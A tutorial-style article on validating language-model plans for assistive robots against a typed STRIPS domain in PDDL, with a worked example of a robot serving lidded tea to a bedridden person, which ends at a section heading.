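# Checking the plans of assistive robots against a typed STRIPS domain in PDDL

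## Assistive robots, learned planners and the symbolic check

An assistive robot helps a person with everyday tasks that disability, illness or age has made difficult, such as eating, fetching things and getting about the house. Engineers have begun to let trained systems, especially large language models, decide what such a robot should do and in what order. A symbolic check tests this plan before the robot moves. A program compares each step with a hand-written description of what each action needs and what it changes, and rejects a plan that does not fit. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a common language for such descriptions. Researchers designed it in 1998 for a competition between planning programs.

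### What assistive robots do

Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, distinguish physically assistive robots, which help by touching people or moving objects (for example, feeding or dressing someone), from socially assistive robots, which help by talking (for example, encouraging someone to exercise). They screened 1,981 papers and kept 87 that tested a physically assistive robot in a user study. The research concentrates on getting around, feeding and housework, in which they include most fetching and carrying. Dressing, washing and managing medicine get little attention relative to the number of people who need help with them. Half of the 87 papers involved no participant with a disability, so there is less evidence of how these robots behave around their intended users than the number of papers suggests.

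Feeding robots are already on sale. Infobae's *Un asistente en la mesa* (2026) describes one, the Obi arm, in use at two care facilities in Victoria, Canada. The user presses a button to choose one of four bowls, and the arm brings the spoon to the user's mouth. The wheelchair-mounted arm in TMJ4's *UW-Milwaukee researchers pioneering robotic arm for wheelchair users* can reach from the floor to the top kitchen shelf, and users who cannot work a joystick can control it by air pressure or a visual system.

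Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that went on sale in May 2026 for nearly $30,000, combines reminders with fetching. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* follows one in the New Hampshire home of Brian Marquis, who has dementia. It leads him through exercises and reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine. The typical model also has a gripper that can fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. Marquis's robot follows a programmed care protocol, under which it prompts him to wash only after he has entered the bathroom. Planning descriptions are built on the same form, an action with a condition that must hold first.

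Most people can easily correct a clumsy household robot by stepping back, taking the cup out of its gripper or pressing the stop button. Someone who cannot leave a bed or lift an arm can do none of these things, so a mistake that would otherwise be a nuisance continues until the robot finishes or a carer comes in. The Los Angeles Times notes that if a humanoid robot trips, the fall itself is a physical danger to a person with limited mobility. Infobae reports that residents in Victoria who eat with the Obi arm remain under observation, even though the arm has collision detection.

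An assistive robot cannot be fenced off like a factory robot, because its purpose involves contact with the user. IEEE's *Assistive robots* therefore includes limits on force and speed, along with redundant emergency stops, among the functional requirements. Such limits govern how an arm moves, but they do not stop it from slowly and gently carrying out the wrong step, such as tipping a cup of near-boiling water towards someone lying down. Catching that kind of error requires checking the plan.

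### Learned planners

A care protocol covers only the situations its author foresaw, and many others arise in homes. Stefanakos (2026) points out in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* that furniture moves, people walk through, and objects turn up in odd places. A learned planner is attractive because it can respond to a request that nobody scripted.

A learned planner is any trained system whose output determines the robot's actions. A language model takes a request in words and writes out steps. A vision-language model also takes camera images. A neural decoder takes recordings of brain signals and picks the command the user most probably intends, perhaps one action from a short menu.

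Suppose a person in bed asks for water. The robot, which has a single gripper, is in the kitchen, and the door between the kitchen and the bedroom is shut. A language model might propose this plan: pick up the bottle, open the bedroom door, go into the bedroom, hand over the bottle. The robot cannot carry it out, because after the first step its only gripper is holding the bottle and can't open the door. A person skimming the plan would probably still approve it, because it reads well.

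A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Training makes its plans resemble good plans, and a strong model may well keep track of the gripper's state. However, the procedure does not guarantee this, and a plan with a gripper error is as fluent as one without.

Language models have become better at planning, but their plans still need checking. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. Later results count against that claim. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 360 newly generated tasks. It solved 245, while the best classical planner (a program that finds plans by systematic search) solved 234. They still ran every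 plan from a language model through the validator VAL and discarded the failures, because a language model does not guarantee that its plans are valid. A high success rate over many tasks does not establish that the one plan a robot is about to carry out for a person in bed is valid.

Asking the model to check its own plan produces more output of the same kind. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that judging which actions are possible in a given state was among the harder tasks for open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

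### Facts, states, operators and plans

A check from outside the model needs a description of the world that a program can compute with. Planning researchers use a simple one made up of facts, which are short statements about named things, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", "the door is shut" or "the gripper is empty". A state is the set of facts that the program treats as true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. If someone opens the door and nobody updates the state, the program continues to treat the door as shut.

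An operator describes a kind of action in general terms. Its preconditions are the facts that must be in the state before the robot may take the action, and its effects are the facts that the action adds to the state or deletes from it. To open a door, for example, the robot might need to be in a room next to the door, with the door shut and the gripper empty. The action adds the fact that the door is open and deletes the fact that it is shut. To pick up an object, the robot must be in the same room as the object and its gripper must be empty. The action adds the fact that the robot is holding the object and deletes the fact that the gripper is empty.

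A plan is a sequence of such actions, with particular objects filled in, that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds. With these definitions, we can find the fault in the water plan by looking up the actions' preconditions and effects. Picking up the bottle deletes "the gripper is empty". Opening the door requires that fact, so the plan fails at its second step. If the robot opens the door first, each action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches it, and the person gets the water.

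### From STRIPS to PDDL

This way of describing actions comes from robotics. Nilsson and Fikes's *STRIPS* (1970), written at the Stanford Research Institute, described a problem-solving program for a robot that had to rearrange objects and find its way around. The formal publication was Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971).

The main difficulty for Nilsson and Fikes was keeping track of what an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system, by Cordell Green, stated the results of actions as axioms of logic. It therefore needed further axioms to establish that a box stays where it is when the robot drives off, and it might have to prove this again after every movement. STRIPS avoids those proofs. Its operators list only the statements they add and delete, and the program assumes that the rest stay true. This saves a great deal of computation, but whoever writes an operator must include every effect,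 because the program assumes that an omitted effect never happens.

The original STRIPS program was more elaborate than what planning researchers now call STRIPS. Its preconditions were formulas of first-order logic, and it needed a theorem prover to decide whether they held. In the simpler version that now goes by the name, a precondition is a fact to look up. One warning in the 1970 note still applies: an operator is different from its associated routine. Applying the operator only changes the model, and the robot moves when the routine runs.

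The organisers of the 1998 planning competition created PDDL because they wanted a common notation for planning problems and a fair way to compare the programs that solved them. In *PDDL*, the manual for version 1.2, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) set out to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates (named properties and relations), the possible actions and what those actions do. They deliberately left out advice on how to find a plan. This makes the language suitable for checking as well as planning, because a description without such advice applies equally to a plan from a language model, a brain-signal decoder or a person.

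A PDDL description has two parts. The domain file holds what stays the same from task to task, mainly the predicates and operators, and the problem file holds the objects, initial state and goal of one task. Ghallab and colleagues expected few planners to handle the whole language, so they divided it into subsets, and each domain file lists at the top the ones it uses. Typed STRIPS is a small part of the language that uses two of these subsets, one for plain STRIPS actions and one for sorting objects into types such as rooms and cups.

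PDDL 1.2 also had a feature for safety constraints. According to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, the subset for the 2000 contest omitted it, along with other features that had gone unused in 1998. To rule out a danger in typed STRIPS, a modeller has to build the rule from ordinary predicates and preconditions.

### Three ways to combine a learned system with a domain

In the most direct arrangement, the learned planner writes the plan and a validator tests it. Kambhampati and colleagues call their version LLM-Modulo. The model guesses a plan, external critics check it, and the model tries again using their feedback. Any guarantee about the result comes from the critics. The loop may end without a valid plan, because the model isn't guaranteed to produce one. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument for this design has held up much better than their view of what language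 models can do, because the argument never depended on the models being bad at planning.

The learned system can also act only as a translator, turning the request into a problem file for a classical planner to solve. If the planner is sound, its plan is valid for that file, so the risk lies in the translation. If the model names the wrong bottle in the goal, the planner will produce a valid plan for the wrong goal. Planning through PDDL seems to help weaker models most. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average success rate of 91.6% with GPT-5-mini on PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks, against 76.6% for the same model alone. With Gemini-3-flash, the two rates were nearly equal.

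The domain can also limit what the learned system is able to output. Before each step, a program lists the actions whose preconditions all hold in the current state, and the learned system may choose only from that list, so it cannot output a step that the domain forbids. The robot may still wander or reach a dead end, because the list doesn't show which actions lead to the goal. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, mention a similar but looser method, in which learned value estimates steer a language model towards actions within the robot's abilities. They note that such steering gives no reliable guarantee of a valid plan.

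Real systems mix these designs. In SCLPlan, which Byrd and colleagues built, a language model writes a goal in PDDL for a symbolic planner to solve. Where that is not enough, the model proposes actions itself and the program checks them against the same domain. On a four-legged robot with an arm, SCLPlan completed all ten test tasks, while the language model alone completed five and the symbolic planner alone completed three. The test was small, but the symbolic planner's result illustrates why people use learned planners despite their drawbacks, since some of the tasks required the robot to deal with people in ways that are hard to write down in advance.

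From here on, "symbolic check" refers to the arrangement in which a learned planner proposes a plan and a validator tests it. This arrangement places the fewest requirements on the learned planner. The validator needs only the planner's output, so the planner can be a commercial model that nobody on the project can alter. The check returns yes or no, whereas the analysis that Stefanakos describes estimates, before the robot sets off, how likely the robot is to complete its mission.

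### From request to motor command

An engineer writes the domain file long before anyone asks the robot for water. When the request arrives, the learned planner receives it with a list of the available actions and a description of the room. Separately, perception software turns sensor readings into facts (the robot is in the kitchen, the door is shut), which go into the problem file as the initial state. The problem file also contains the goal, that the person has the bottle. If the learned planner writes the goal and gets it wrong, the check will test the plan against the wrong goal.

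The learned planner often returns its steps in ordinary language, and a small program rewrites each one as an operator name with named objects. A step that matches no operator fails during this rewriting. The validator then reads the domain file, the problem file and the rewritten plan, without observing the room itself. Starting from the initial state, it checks each step's preconditions and applies its effects to get the next state, then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

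If the plan fails validation, the validator can report the step and the missing fact, and the learned planner tries again. After a set number of failures, the robot should stay where it is and ask for help. If the plan passes, an execution program takes the steps in order and calls a routine for each, such as driving through a doorway or closing the gripper around a bottle. The routine works out a path and a grip from the current sensor readings, and a controller converts these into motor commands many times a second. The validator has finished by then, unless the designers run it again between steps, so only the force limits and emergency stops protect the person from the arm.

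## Writing an assistive-robot domain in PDDL 1.2

Ana is in bed and has asked for tea. The robot and the cup are in the kitchen. The robot has one gripper, and the cup has no lid. The robot must put a lid on the cup before handing over the tea, and Ana must be ready to take it. Two short text files contain everything a validator needs to check a plan for this task.

PDDL's syntax resembles that of the programming language Lisp. Every expression is in parentheses, with a keyword or name followed by its arguments, so `(holding robot1 tea)` is the predicate `holding` applied to `robot1` and `tea`. Keywords start with a colon and variables with a question mark. A semicolon starts a comment that runs to the end of the line. PDDL is case-insensitive, so `Ana` and `ana` are the same name.

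### The domain file

The file opens with its name and the parts of the language it uses.

```
(define (domain bedside-care)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
```

`define` begins the definition, and its closing parenthesis comes at the end of the file. `(domain bedside-care)` names the domain so that problem files can refer to it. The `:requirements` line lists the flags `:strips` and `:typing`, for the two subsets that make up typed STRIPS. A program that cannot handle a listed flag can reject the file instead of misreading it. In the 1998 manual by Ghallab and colleagues, a domain file without this line counts as `:strips` alone.

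```
  (:types robot person location item - object
          hot-drink - item)
```

Each name in this list takes the type given after the next hyphen. Robots, persons, locations and items are therefore kinds of `object`, the built-in type that covers everything, and a hot drink is a kind of item. The list `item - object robot person location hot-drink - item` would also be legal PDDL, but it would make robots, persons and locations kinds of item too. The pick-up operator below would then accept Ana as the thing to pick up, and only the lack of a fact giving her position as an item would prevent the action.

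The predicates come next. Each declaration fixes a name, the number of arguments and their types.

```
  (:predicates
    (robot-at ?r - robot ?l - location)   ; the robot is at this place
    (item-at ?i - item ?l - location)     ; the item stands at this place
    (holding ?r - robot ?i - item)        ; the item is in the gripper
    (gripper-empty ?r - robot)            ; nothing is in the gripper
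    (lidded ?d - hot-drink)               ; the cup has its lid on
    (unlidded ?d - hot-drink)             ; the cup is open
    (connected ?from ?to - location)      ; the robot can drive this way
    (beside ?l - location ?p - person)    ; the place is within reach of the person
    (ready ?p - person)                   ; the person is awake, upright and expecting the drink
    (has ?p - person ?d - hot-drink))     ; the person has the drink
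```

The comments are for human readers, because predicate names carry no meaning in PDDL. The Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that no predicate has a meaning of its own except the special predicate `=`. Renaming `lidded` to `p7` throughout both files would not change which plans the validator accepts. The meaning of `lidded` comes entirely from the initial state and the operators that add, delete or require it.

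The hyphen between a variable and its type needs a space on each side. Without the spaces, `?r-robot` is an untyped variable named `r-robot`. In an operator this usually causes an error, because the body uses `?r`, which is undeclared. In the predicate list nothing refers back to the variable, so the mistake causes no such error, and `(gripper-empty ?r-robot)` declares a predicate that accepts any object.

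Five operators follow. PDDL's keyword for an operator is `:action`.

```
  (:action move
    :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - location)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?r ?to) (not (robot-at ?r ?from))))
```

`:parameters` lists the variables that a plan must fill in. `:precondition` uses `and` to join the facts that must be in the state: the robot is at the starting place, and it can drive from there to the destination. `:effect` adds the new position and deletes the old one. An effect deletes a fact by putting `not` in front of it, because PDDL has no separate list of deletions.

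A robot needs only a destination to carry out a move. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) explains that the extra `?from` parameter lets the action's effect remove the old location from the current facts. A learned planner may well write just "go to the bedside", in which case the program that rewrites its steps has to supply the starting place.

The `connected` condition also blocks a move from a place to itself. Without it, `(move robot1 kitchen kitchen)` would add and delete the same fact, and a program that applied the deletion last would leave the robot with no location. In the manual's briefcase example, Ghallab and colleagues prevent this with `(not (= ?m ?l))`, which requires the additional flag `:equality`.

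```
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?r - robot ?i - item ?l - location)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (item-at ?i ?l) (gripper-empty ?r))
    :effect (and (holding ?r ?i)
                 (not (item-at ?i ?l)) (not (gripper-empty ?r))))

  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?r - robot ?i - item ?l - location)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (holding ?r ?i))
    :effect (and (item-at ?i ?l) (gripper-empty ?r)
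                 (not (holding ?r ?i))))
```

`pick-up` has the preconditions and effects described for the water bottle, and it also deletes the item's location, so an item in the gripper has no location of its own. `put-down` reverses these effects at the robot's current location. It accepts any item, including a hot drink, and has no precondition about a lid.

```
  (:action fit-lid
    :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?l - location)
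    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (item-at ?d ?l)
                       (gripper-empty ?r) (unlidded ?d))
    :effect (and (lidded ?d) (not (unlidded ?d))))
```

The robot needs its gripper to fit the lid, so the gripper must be empty and the cup must be standing at the robot's location. The lid is not an object in this domain, which assumes that the robot carries a supply of lids on its base and can fit one anywhere.

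```
  (:action serve
    :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?p - person ?l - location)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (beside ?l ?p) (holding ?r ?d)
                       (lidded ?d) (ready ?p))
    :effect (and (has ?p ?d) (gripper-empty ?r)
                 (not (holding ?r ?d))))
)
```

`serve` requires that the robot is at the place, the place is beside the person, the drink is in the gripper, the lid is on and the person is ready. Its effects give the person the drink and free the gripper. The drink still has no location afterwards, so `pick-up` cannot take it back from Ana. The last parenthesis closes `define`.

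### The problem file

```
(define (problem tea-for-ana)
  (:domain bedside-care)
  (:objects robot1 - robot
            ana - person
            kitchen bedside - location
            tea - hot-drink
            remote - item)
  (:init (robot-at robot1 kitchen)
         (gripper-empty robot1)
         (item-at tea kitchen)
         (unlidded tea)
         (item-at remote bedside)
         (connected kitchen bedside)
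         (connected bedside kitchen)
         (beside bedside ana)
         (ready ana))
  (:goal (has ana tea)))
```

The first line names the problem, and `:domain` links it to the domain file. `:objects` lists everything in this task, with its type: the robot, Ana, two places, the tea and the remote control for Ana's television. The 1998 manual allows an object to be left out if its type is clear from the initial state. *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) made the full list compulsory, and there is little reason to omit it.

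`:init` defines the initial state, with the robot in the kitchen with an empty gripper, the open cup of tea in the kitchen, and the remote control at the bedside. Both `connected` facts are necessary because PDDL does not infer that a route from the kitchen to the bedside also runs the other way. The last two lines record that the bedside is within Ana's reach and that she is ready.

Nothing in the file denies that the tea has a lid or that Ana already has it. Under the closed-world assumption, leaving a fact out is enough to make it false. `:goal` gives the one fact that must hold at the end. A plan that reaches it has four steps:

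```
(fit-lid robot1 tea kitchen)
(pick-up robot1 tea kitchen)
(move robot1 kitchen bedside)
(serve robot1 tea ana bedside)
```

No operator adds or deletes `connected`, `beside` or `ready`. The Australian National University guide calls such predicates static, meaning that facts listed in `:init` stay true for the whole plan and facts omitted from it stay false. This suits a corridor better than it suits `ready`, because Ana may lie back down while the robot is still in the kitchen, and no step in any plan would make `ready` false.

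### What the types do

Instantiation fills an operator's parameters with named objects. Fern (2008) states in *The STRIPS Subset of PDDL for the Learning Track of IPC-08* that, in a typed domain, only a choice of objects that respects the types produces an action. With the six objects in the problem file, `move`, `pick-up` and `put-down` have four instantiations each, and `fit-lid` and `serve` have two each, for a total of 16. Without types, any object could fill any parameter, so the four operators with three parameters would have 6³ = 216 instantiations each and `serve`, with four parameters, would have 6⁴ = 1,296, for a total of 2,160. Most of these would be meaningless, such as moving the tea from Ana to the remote control.

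An action parameter accepts objects of its declared type or any subtype. The tea is a hot drink and every hot drink is an item, so `pick-up` and `put-down` accept it. The remote control is an item but not a hot drink, so `(serve robot1 remote ana bedside)` is not an instantiation of `serve`. If a learned planner proposes this step, a validator can reject it without checking the state.

An untyped version of the domain would also reject this step, because `serve` requires `(lidded remote)` and that fact is never true. But the feedback would be worse. Given an error saying that the remote control lacks a lid, a learned planner may add a step to fit one. The type error identifies the actual mistake, which is that the remote control is the wrong kind of thing to serve.

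Types make a domain more convenient to write but don't increase what it can express. Fern describes how the organisers of a 2008 competition turned each typed domain into an equivalent untyped one. They declared a one-place predicate for every type and added it to the preconditions, so the parameter `?b - block` became `?b` with the precondition `(block ?b)`. The same method would give `serve` the precondition `(hot-drink ?d)`, and the problem file would list `(hot-drink tea)`. With subtypes, it would also have to list `(item tea)`, because the domain would no longer declare `hot-drink` a subtype of `item`.

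Ghallab and colleagues describe a type as a timeless predicate with one argument. No operator can change an object's type, so giving the tea the type of hot drink means treating it as hot throughout the task, even if it stands in the kitchen for two hours. Anything that can change during a task has to be represented by a predicate instead, as the lid is here.

Tools differ in how well they report mistakes of this kind. The documentation of the planner Fast Downward lists a known bug in which facts with an undeclared predicate, an unknown object or the wrong number of arguments may cause errors that the program does not report correctly. A separate syntax checker is therefore useful for new files. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) uses the parser of the validator VAL for this purpose. A vision-language model writes the domain and problem files from a single demonstration of a task, and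 the system returns any errors the parser finds to the model for correction.

### Negation under :strips

The natural precondition for `fit-lid` seems to be `(not (lidded ?d))`, which needs no separate `unlidded` predicate. PDDL documents differ on whether `:strips` permits this precondition.

In the 1998 grammar, a precondition may be a fact, a negated fact or several of these joined by `and`, and none of this needs an extra flag. Other constructions do:

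| Construction | Flag in PDDL 1.2 |
|---|---|
| `or`, `imply`, or `not` around a compound condition | `:disjunctive-preconditions` |
| `exists` in a precondition | `:existential-preconditions` |
| `forall` in a precondition | `:universal-preconditions` |
| `when` or `forall` in an effect | `:conditional-effects` |
| `=` between two objects | `:equality` |
| quantities that change | `:fluents` |

So `(not (lidded ?d))` is legal in PDDL 1.2 under `:strips` alone. Bacchus defined a smaller language for the 2000 competition, and a revision dated 14 February removed negative preconditions from STRIPS actions, leaving only positive facts joined by `and`. According to the International Planning Competition, every later version extends this smaller language, not the original. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) lists a separate flag for negation, `:negative-preconditions`, and *BNF Description of PDDL3.0*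 (Gerevini and Long, 2005) requires that flag for a negated fact in a precondition.

Practice is looser than any of these documents. Green's sample domain in *PDDL 1.2* declares only `:strips` and `:typing`, yet its wall-building operator has two negated preconditions. The 1998 grammar allows this, but the 2005 grammar requires a flag that the file lacks. Fast Downward accepts negation, but Linköping University's *Planning Domains and Problem Instances in PDDL* advises against negated preconditions because some planners do not handle them correctly. The Australian National University guide mentions that some planners may accept them only for static predicates.

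If a tool rejected the file, the engineer would notice, so no harm would be done. A tool that reads the file but handles the `not` wrongly is much worse in a symbolic check, because it could pass a plan that breaks the condition. The tea domain uses only positive facts as preconditions, and these mean the same thing in all these versions.

### Opposite predicates

An author can always replace a negated fact with a second predicate that is true exactly when the original is false. Here are the two ways of writing `fit-lid`:

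```
; with negation
:precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (item-at ?d ?l)
                   (gripper-empty ?r) (not (lidded ?d)))
:effect (lidded ?d)

; with an opposite predicate
:precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (item-at ?d ?l)
                   (gripper-empty ?r) (unlidded ?d))
:effect (and (lidded ?d) (not (unlidded ?d)))
```

The trick is common. Green's *Requirements (PDDL 2.1)* pairs `rover-charged` with `rover-not-charged`, and maumagnaguagno (2016) replaces `(not (clean ?space))` with `(dirty ?space)`. Some planners do much the same internally. On Fast Downward's issue tracker, gabi (2010) lists three ways to handle negative preconditions, one of which is to compile them away early, as the planner FF does.

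PDDL does not treat the two predicates as opposites, so the author has to keep them consistent. For every hot drink, `:init` must list exactly one of `lidded` and `unlidded`. Every operator that adds one must delete the other, and every operator that deletes one must add the other. If both files follow these rules, exactly one of the two facts holds for each drink at the start, and every action preserves this, so it holds in every state the robot can reach.

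The predicate declarations alone do not rule out impossible states. With six objects, the ten predicates can form 19 different facts, which can be combined into 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets. Most of these sets describe impossible situations, such as a cup that is both open and lidded or a robot in two places at once. Starting from the `:init` above, the operators can reach 38 of the sets. A typo in `:init` can start the robot from an unreachable set, and a validator that only tests preconditions and applies effects will continue from there without reporting the error.

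If someone later adds an operator for taking the lid off, they might delete `(lidded ?d)` but forget to add `(unlidded ?d)`. After the robot removed a lid, the cup would be neither lidded nor unlidded, so `fit-lid` would no longer apply and the validator would reject sensible plans for no visible reason. Negation would prevent this mistake, because there would be only one fact to maintain.

The second predicate does help when information is missing. Suppose the camera cannot see whether the cup has a lid, and the perception software records nothing about it. With negation, the cup is treated as open under the closed-world assumption, and the validator will accept a step that fits a lid to a cup that may already have one. With the opposite predicate, neither fact is in the state, so both `fit-lid` and `serve` are blocked and the robot has to look again or ask. That seems the better default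 for a robot beside someone who cannot get out of its way.

### Living without "or", quantifiers and conditional effects

`gripper-empty` is also an opposite predicate, though a less obvious one. It means that the robot is holding no item. Expressing this directly as `(not (exists (?i - item) (holding ?r ?i)))` would require two more flags in PDDL 1.2. The substitute works because the gripper holds at most one item, so putting that item down always empties it.

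The same trick fails for a bedside table that can hold more than one item. To require that the table be clear, an author can declare `(clear ?l)` and have `put-down` delete it. But `pick-up` cannot safely add it back, because removing one of two items does not clear the table. Typed STRIPS cannot test whether other items remain, so the author would have to allow only one item per table or keep count of the items.

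Counting is possible but clumsy. Fox and Long illustrate basic PDDL with a vehicle whose fuel levels are three objects, `full`, `half` and `empty`. The facts `(next full half)` and `(next half empty)` put them in order, and each drive moves the vehicle one level down. The same method could represent the number of items on a table, or the temperature of the tea with objects such as `scalding`, `warm` and `cool`. This method only works for a handful of levels that the author has chosen in advance.

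An "or" in a precondition becomes two operators. If the robot may serve either when Ana is ready or when a carer is present, one version of `serve` requires Ana to be ready, another requires a carer to be present, and the rest is identical. An effect that depends on circumstances also needs separate operators. A button that turns a lamp on when it is off, and off when it is on, becomes two operators with opposite preconditions. An operator with *k* independent two-way choices becomes 2ᵏ operators, and a later correction can be missed in any of them.

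Choosing different facts often removes the need for `forall` and `when`. In the briefcase example, each object inside the briefcase keeps its own location, so the effect of moving the briefcase has to use `forall` to go through all objects and `when` to select the ones inside. The tea domain avoids this by deleting the cup's location at `pick-up`. While the robot holds the cup, only the robot's location is recorded, so `move` doesn't have to update the cup's.

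### Later versions, and why the old core survives

Each later version appeared with a planning competition. The table below lists their main additions, taken from the International Planning Competition's list, and its last column applies them to Ana's tea.

| Version | Competition | Main additions | Use in the tea example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2002 | numbers, actions with a duration, measures of plan quality | the tea's temperature in degrees, the length of the drive |
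| 2.2 | 2004 | predicates computed from other facts, facts that change at a set time | `gripper-empty` computed from `holding`, a carer who arrives at nine |
| 3.0 | 2006 | constraints on the whole course of a plan, preferences | a condition on every state along the way, a favourite cup |
| 3.1 | 2008 | functions whose values are objects | a location function that gives each item a single place |

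Planners have been slow to support newer PDDL features. The Australian National University guide, which covers versions up to 3.1, notes that most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it, and it advises using the simplest constructs that will express the problem. Of the flags listed in Green and Dolejsi's *Requirements (PDDL 1.2)*, only `:strips` and `:typing` are rated as universally supported.

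Fox and Long designed PDDL 2.1 so that existing domains in common use would remain valid, so a typed STRIPS file works as both a PDDL 1.2 file and a file in the later versions. In papers, "PDDL 1.2" often means little more than this common core, sometimes with one or two extra flags. Kamale and Berenson's 2026 system uses typed PDDL with negative preconditions for its household and engine-maintenance tasks. Laule and colleagues, also in 2026, built a benchmark of 711 planning problems in 23 domains and limited it to `:strips`, `:typing` and four other flags, with no numbers or durations.

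There is also a technical reason to leave numbers out. With a finite list of objects and no numbers, an operator has finitely many instantiations, so a planner can list them all before it starts to search. Fox and Long cite a proof by Malte Helmert that numeric expressions, even in the restricted form they chose, make planning undecidable, which means no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists.

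That result matters less for a symbolic check than for a planner, because a validator receives a finished plan and doesn't have to search for one. For actions without duration, numbers add only some arithmetic at each step. An engineer who only needs a validator could well use version 2.1 and record the temperature of the tea in degrees. Typed STRIPS remains attractive when a classical planner must also use the domain file, for example one that takes over after the learned planner has failed several times. It is also easier to review. A nurse or an occupational therapist who has never programmed can read the five preconditions of `serve` and notice if one is missing, which is harder when the conditions contain quantifiers and arithmetic.

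## How a plan is checked and what acceptance proves

The procedure for checking a plan and the proof that it works are both short. Most of the difficulty is in using that proof to support a claim about Ana's bedroom.

### The transition function

In typed STRIPS an action *a*, meaning an instantiated operator, consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). For `(fit-lid robot1 tea kitchen)` these are:

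```
pre = { (robot-at robot1 kitchen), (item-at tea kitchen),
        (gripper-empty robot1), (unlidded tea) }
add = { (lidded tea) }
del = { (unlidded tea) }
```

The robot may take the action in state *s* if every precondition is in *s*, written pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. The state that follows is

*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The transition function removes the facts in the action's delete set from *s*, then adds those in its add set. Facts in neither set stay unchanged.

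When an action adds and deletes the same fact, the deletion happens first, so the fact is true afterward. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) defines the same order. The `connected` precondition of `move` guards against programs that use the opposite order.

### The checking algorithm

```
check(domain, problem, plan)
 1  parse the three texts; if one breaks the grammar, reject
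 2  if a file uses an undeclared name or a wrong type, reject
 3  s := the facts in :init
 4  for each step of the plan, in order:
 5      find the operator the step names; if there is none, reject
 6      if the objects do not fit its parameters, reject
 7      instantiate the operator to get pre, add and del
 8      if a fact in pre is missing from s, reject and report it
 9      s := (s - del) ∪ add
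10  if a fact in the goal is missing from s, reject and report it
11  accept
```

It helps to know which line produced a rejection. If the fault is in the domain file, the engineer has to fix it, and asking the learned planner for another plan would waste an attempt. The proposal to serve Ana the remote control fails at line 6. Lines 8 and 10 catch plans that use the right names and types but don't work.

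Some checkers continue after the first error. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, built a symbolic engine for training household planners. It logs a violated precondition and carries on, so that each failed plan yields as much feedback as possible. They therefore keep two scores. The first counts every plan that reaches the whole goal, even with errors, and the second counts only those that reach it without violating a precondition. In their example, a plan that puts a candle into an unopened gift basket may still satisfy part of the goal, although no robot could carry it out. Only the second score is useful for a robot that is about to act.

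### Two plans for Ana's tea

Five of the nine facts in `:init` stay true throughout both plans below: the remote control is at the bedside, the two `connected` facts hold, the bedside is within Ana's reach, and Ana is ready. The tables show only the rest of the state.

The first plan is the one given with the problem file.

| Step | Rest of the state after the step |
|---|---|
| (start) | `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` `(gripper-empty robot1)` `(item-at tea kitchen)` `(unlidded tea)` |
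| `(fit-lid robot1 tea kitchen)` | `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` `(gripper-empty robot1)` `(item-at tea kitchen)` `(lidded tea)` |
| `(pick-up robot1 tea kitchen)` | `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` `(holding robot1 tea)` `(lidded tea)` |
| `(move robot1 kitchen bedside)` | `(robot-at robot1 bedside)` `(holding robot1 tea)` `(lidded tea)` |
| `(serve robot1 tea ana bedside)` | `(robot-at robot1 bedside)` `(gripper-empty robot1)` `(has ana tea)` `(lidded tea)` |

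Each action's preconditions are in the state on the row above it or among the five constant facts. The last state contains the goal, `(has ana tea)`, so the validator accepts the plan.

The second plan leaves out the lid.

| Step | Rest of the state after the step |
|---|---|
| (start) | `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` `(gripper-empty robot1)` `(item-at tea kitchen)` `(unlidded tea)` |
| `(pick-up robot1 tea kitchen)` | `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` `(holding robot1 tea)` `(unlidded tea)` |
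| `(move robot1 kitchen bedside)` | `(robot-at robot1 bedside)` `(holding robot1 tea)` `(unlidded tea)` |
| `(serve robot1 tea ana bedside)` | rejected: `(lidded tea)` is missing |

Only four of the five preconditions of `serve` hold at this point, so the validator reports the step and the missing fact.

A learned planner may well try to repair the plan by inserting `(fit-lid robot1 tea bedside)` just before `serve`, but this also fails because the gripper is full and the cup has not been put down. Fitting the lid in the kitchen works. So does a six-step plan in which the robot drives to the bedside, puts the cup down, fits the lid, picks the cup up again and serves it. The validator accepts this longer plan even though the robot carries an open cup of hot tea through the house, because `move` has no precondition about lids. A domain author who wants such plans rejected has to add that precondition.

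VAL, the validator most planning researchers use, can suggest repairs as well as report faults. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) developed this feature for a space operations project in which people wrote plans, read VAL's advice and tried again. A learned planner can take the person's place in the same loop.

### The cost of checking and the cost of planning

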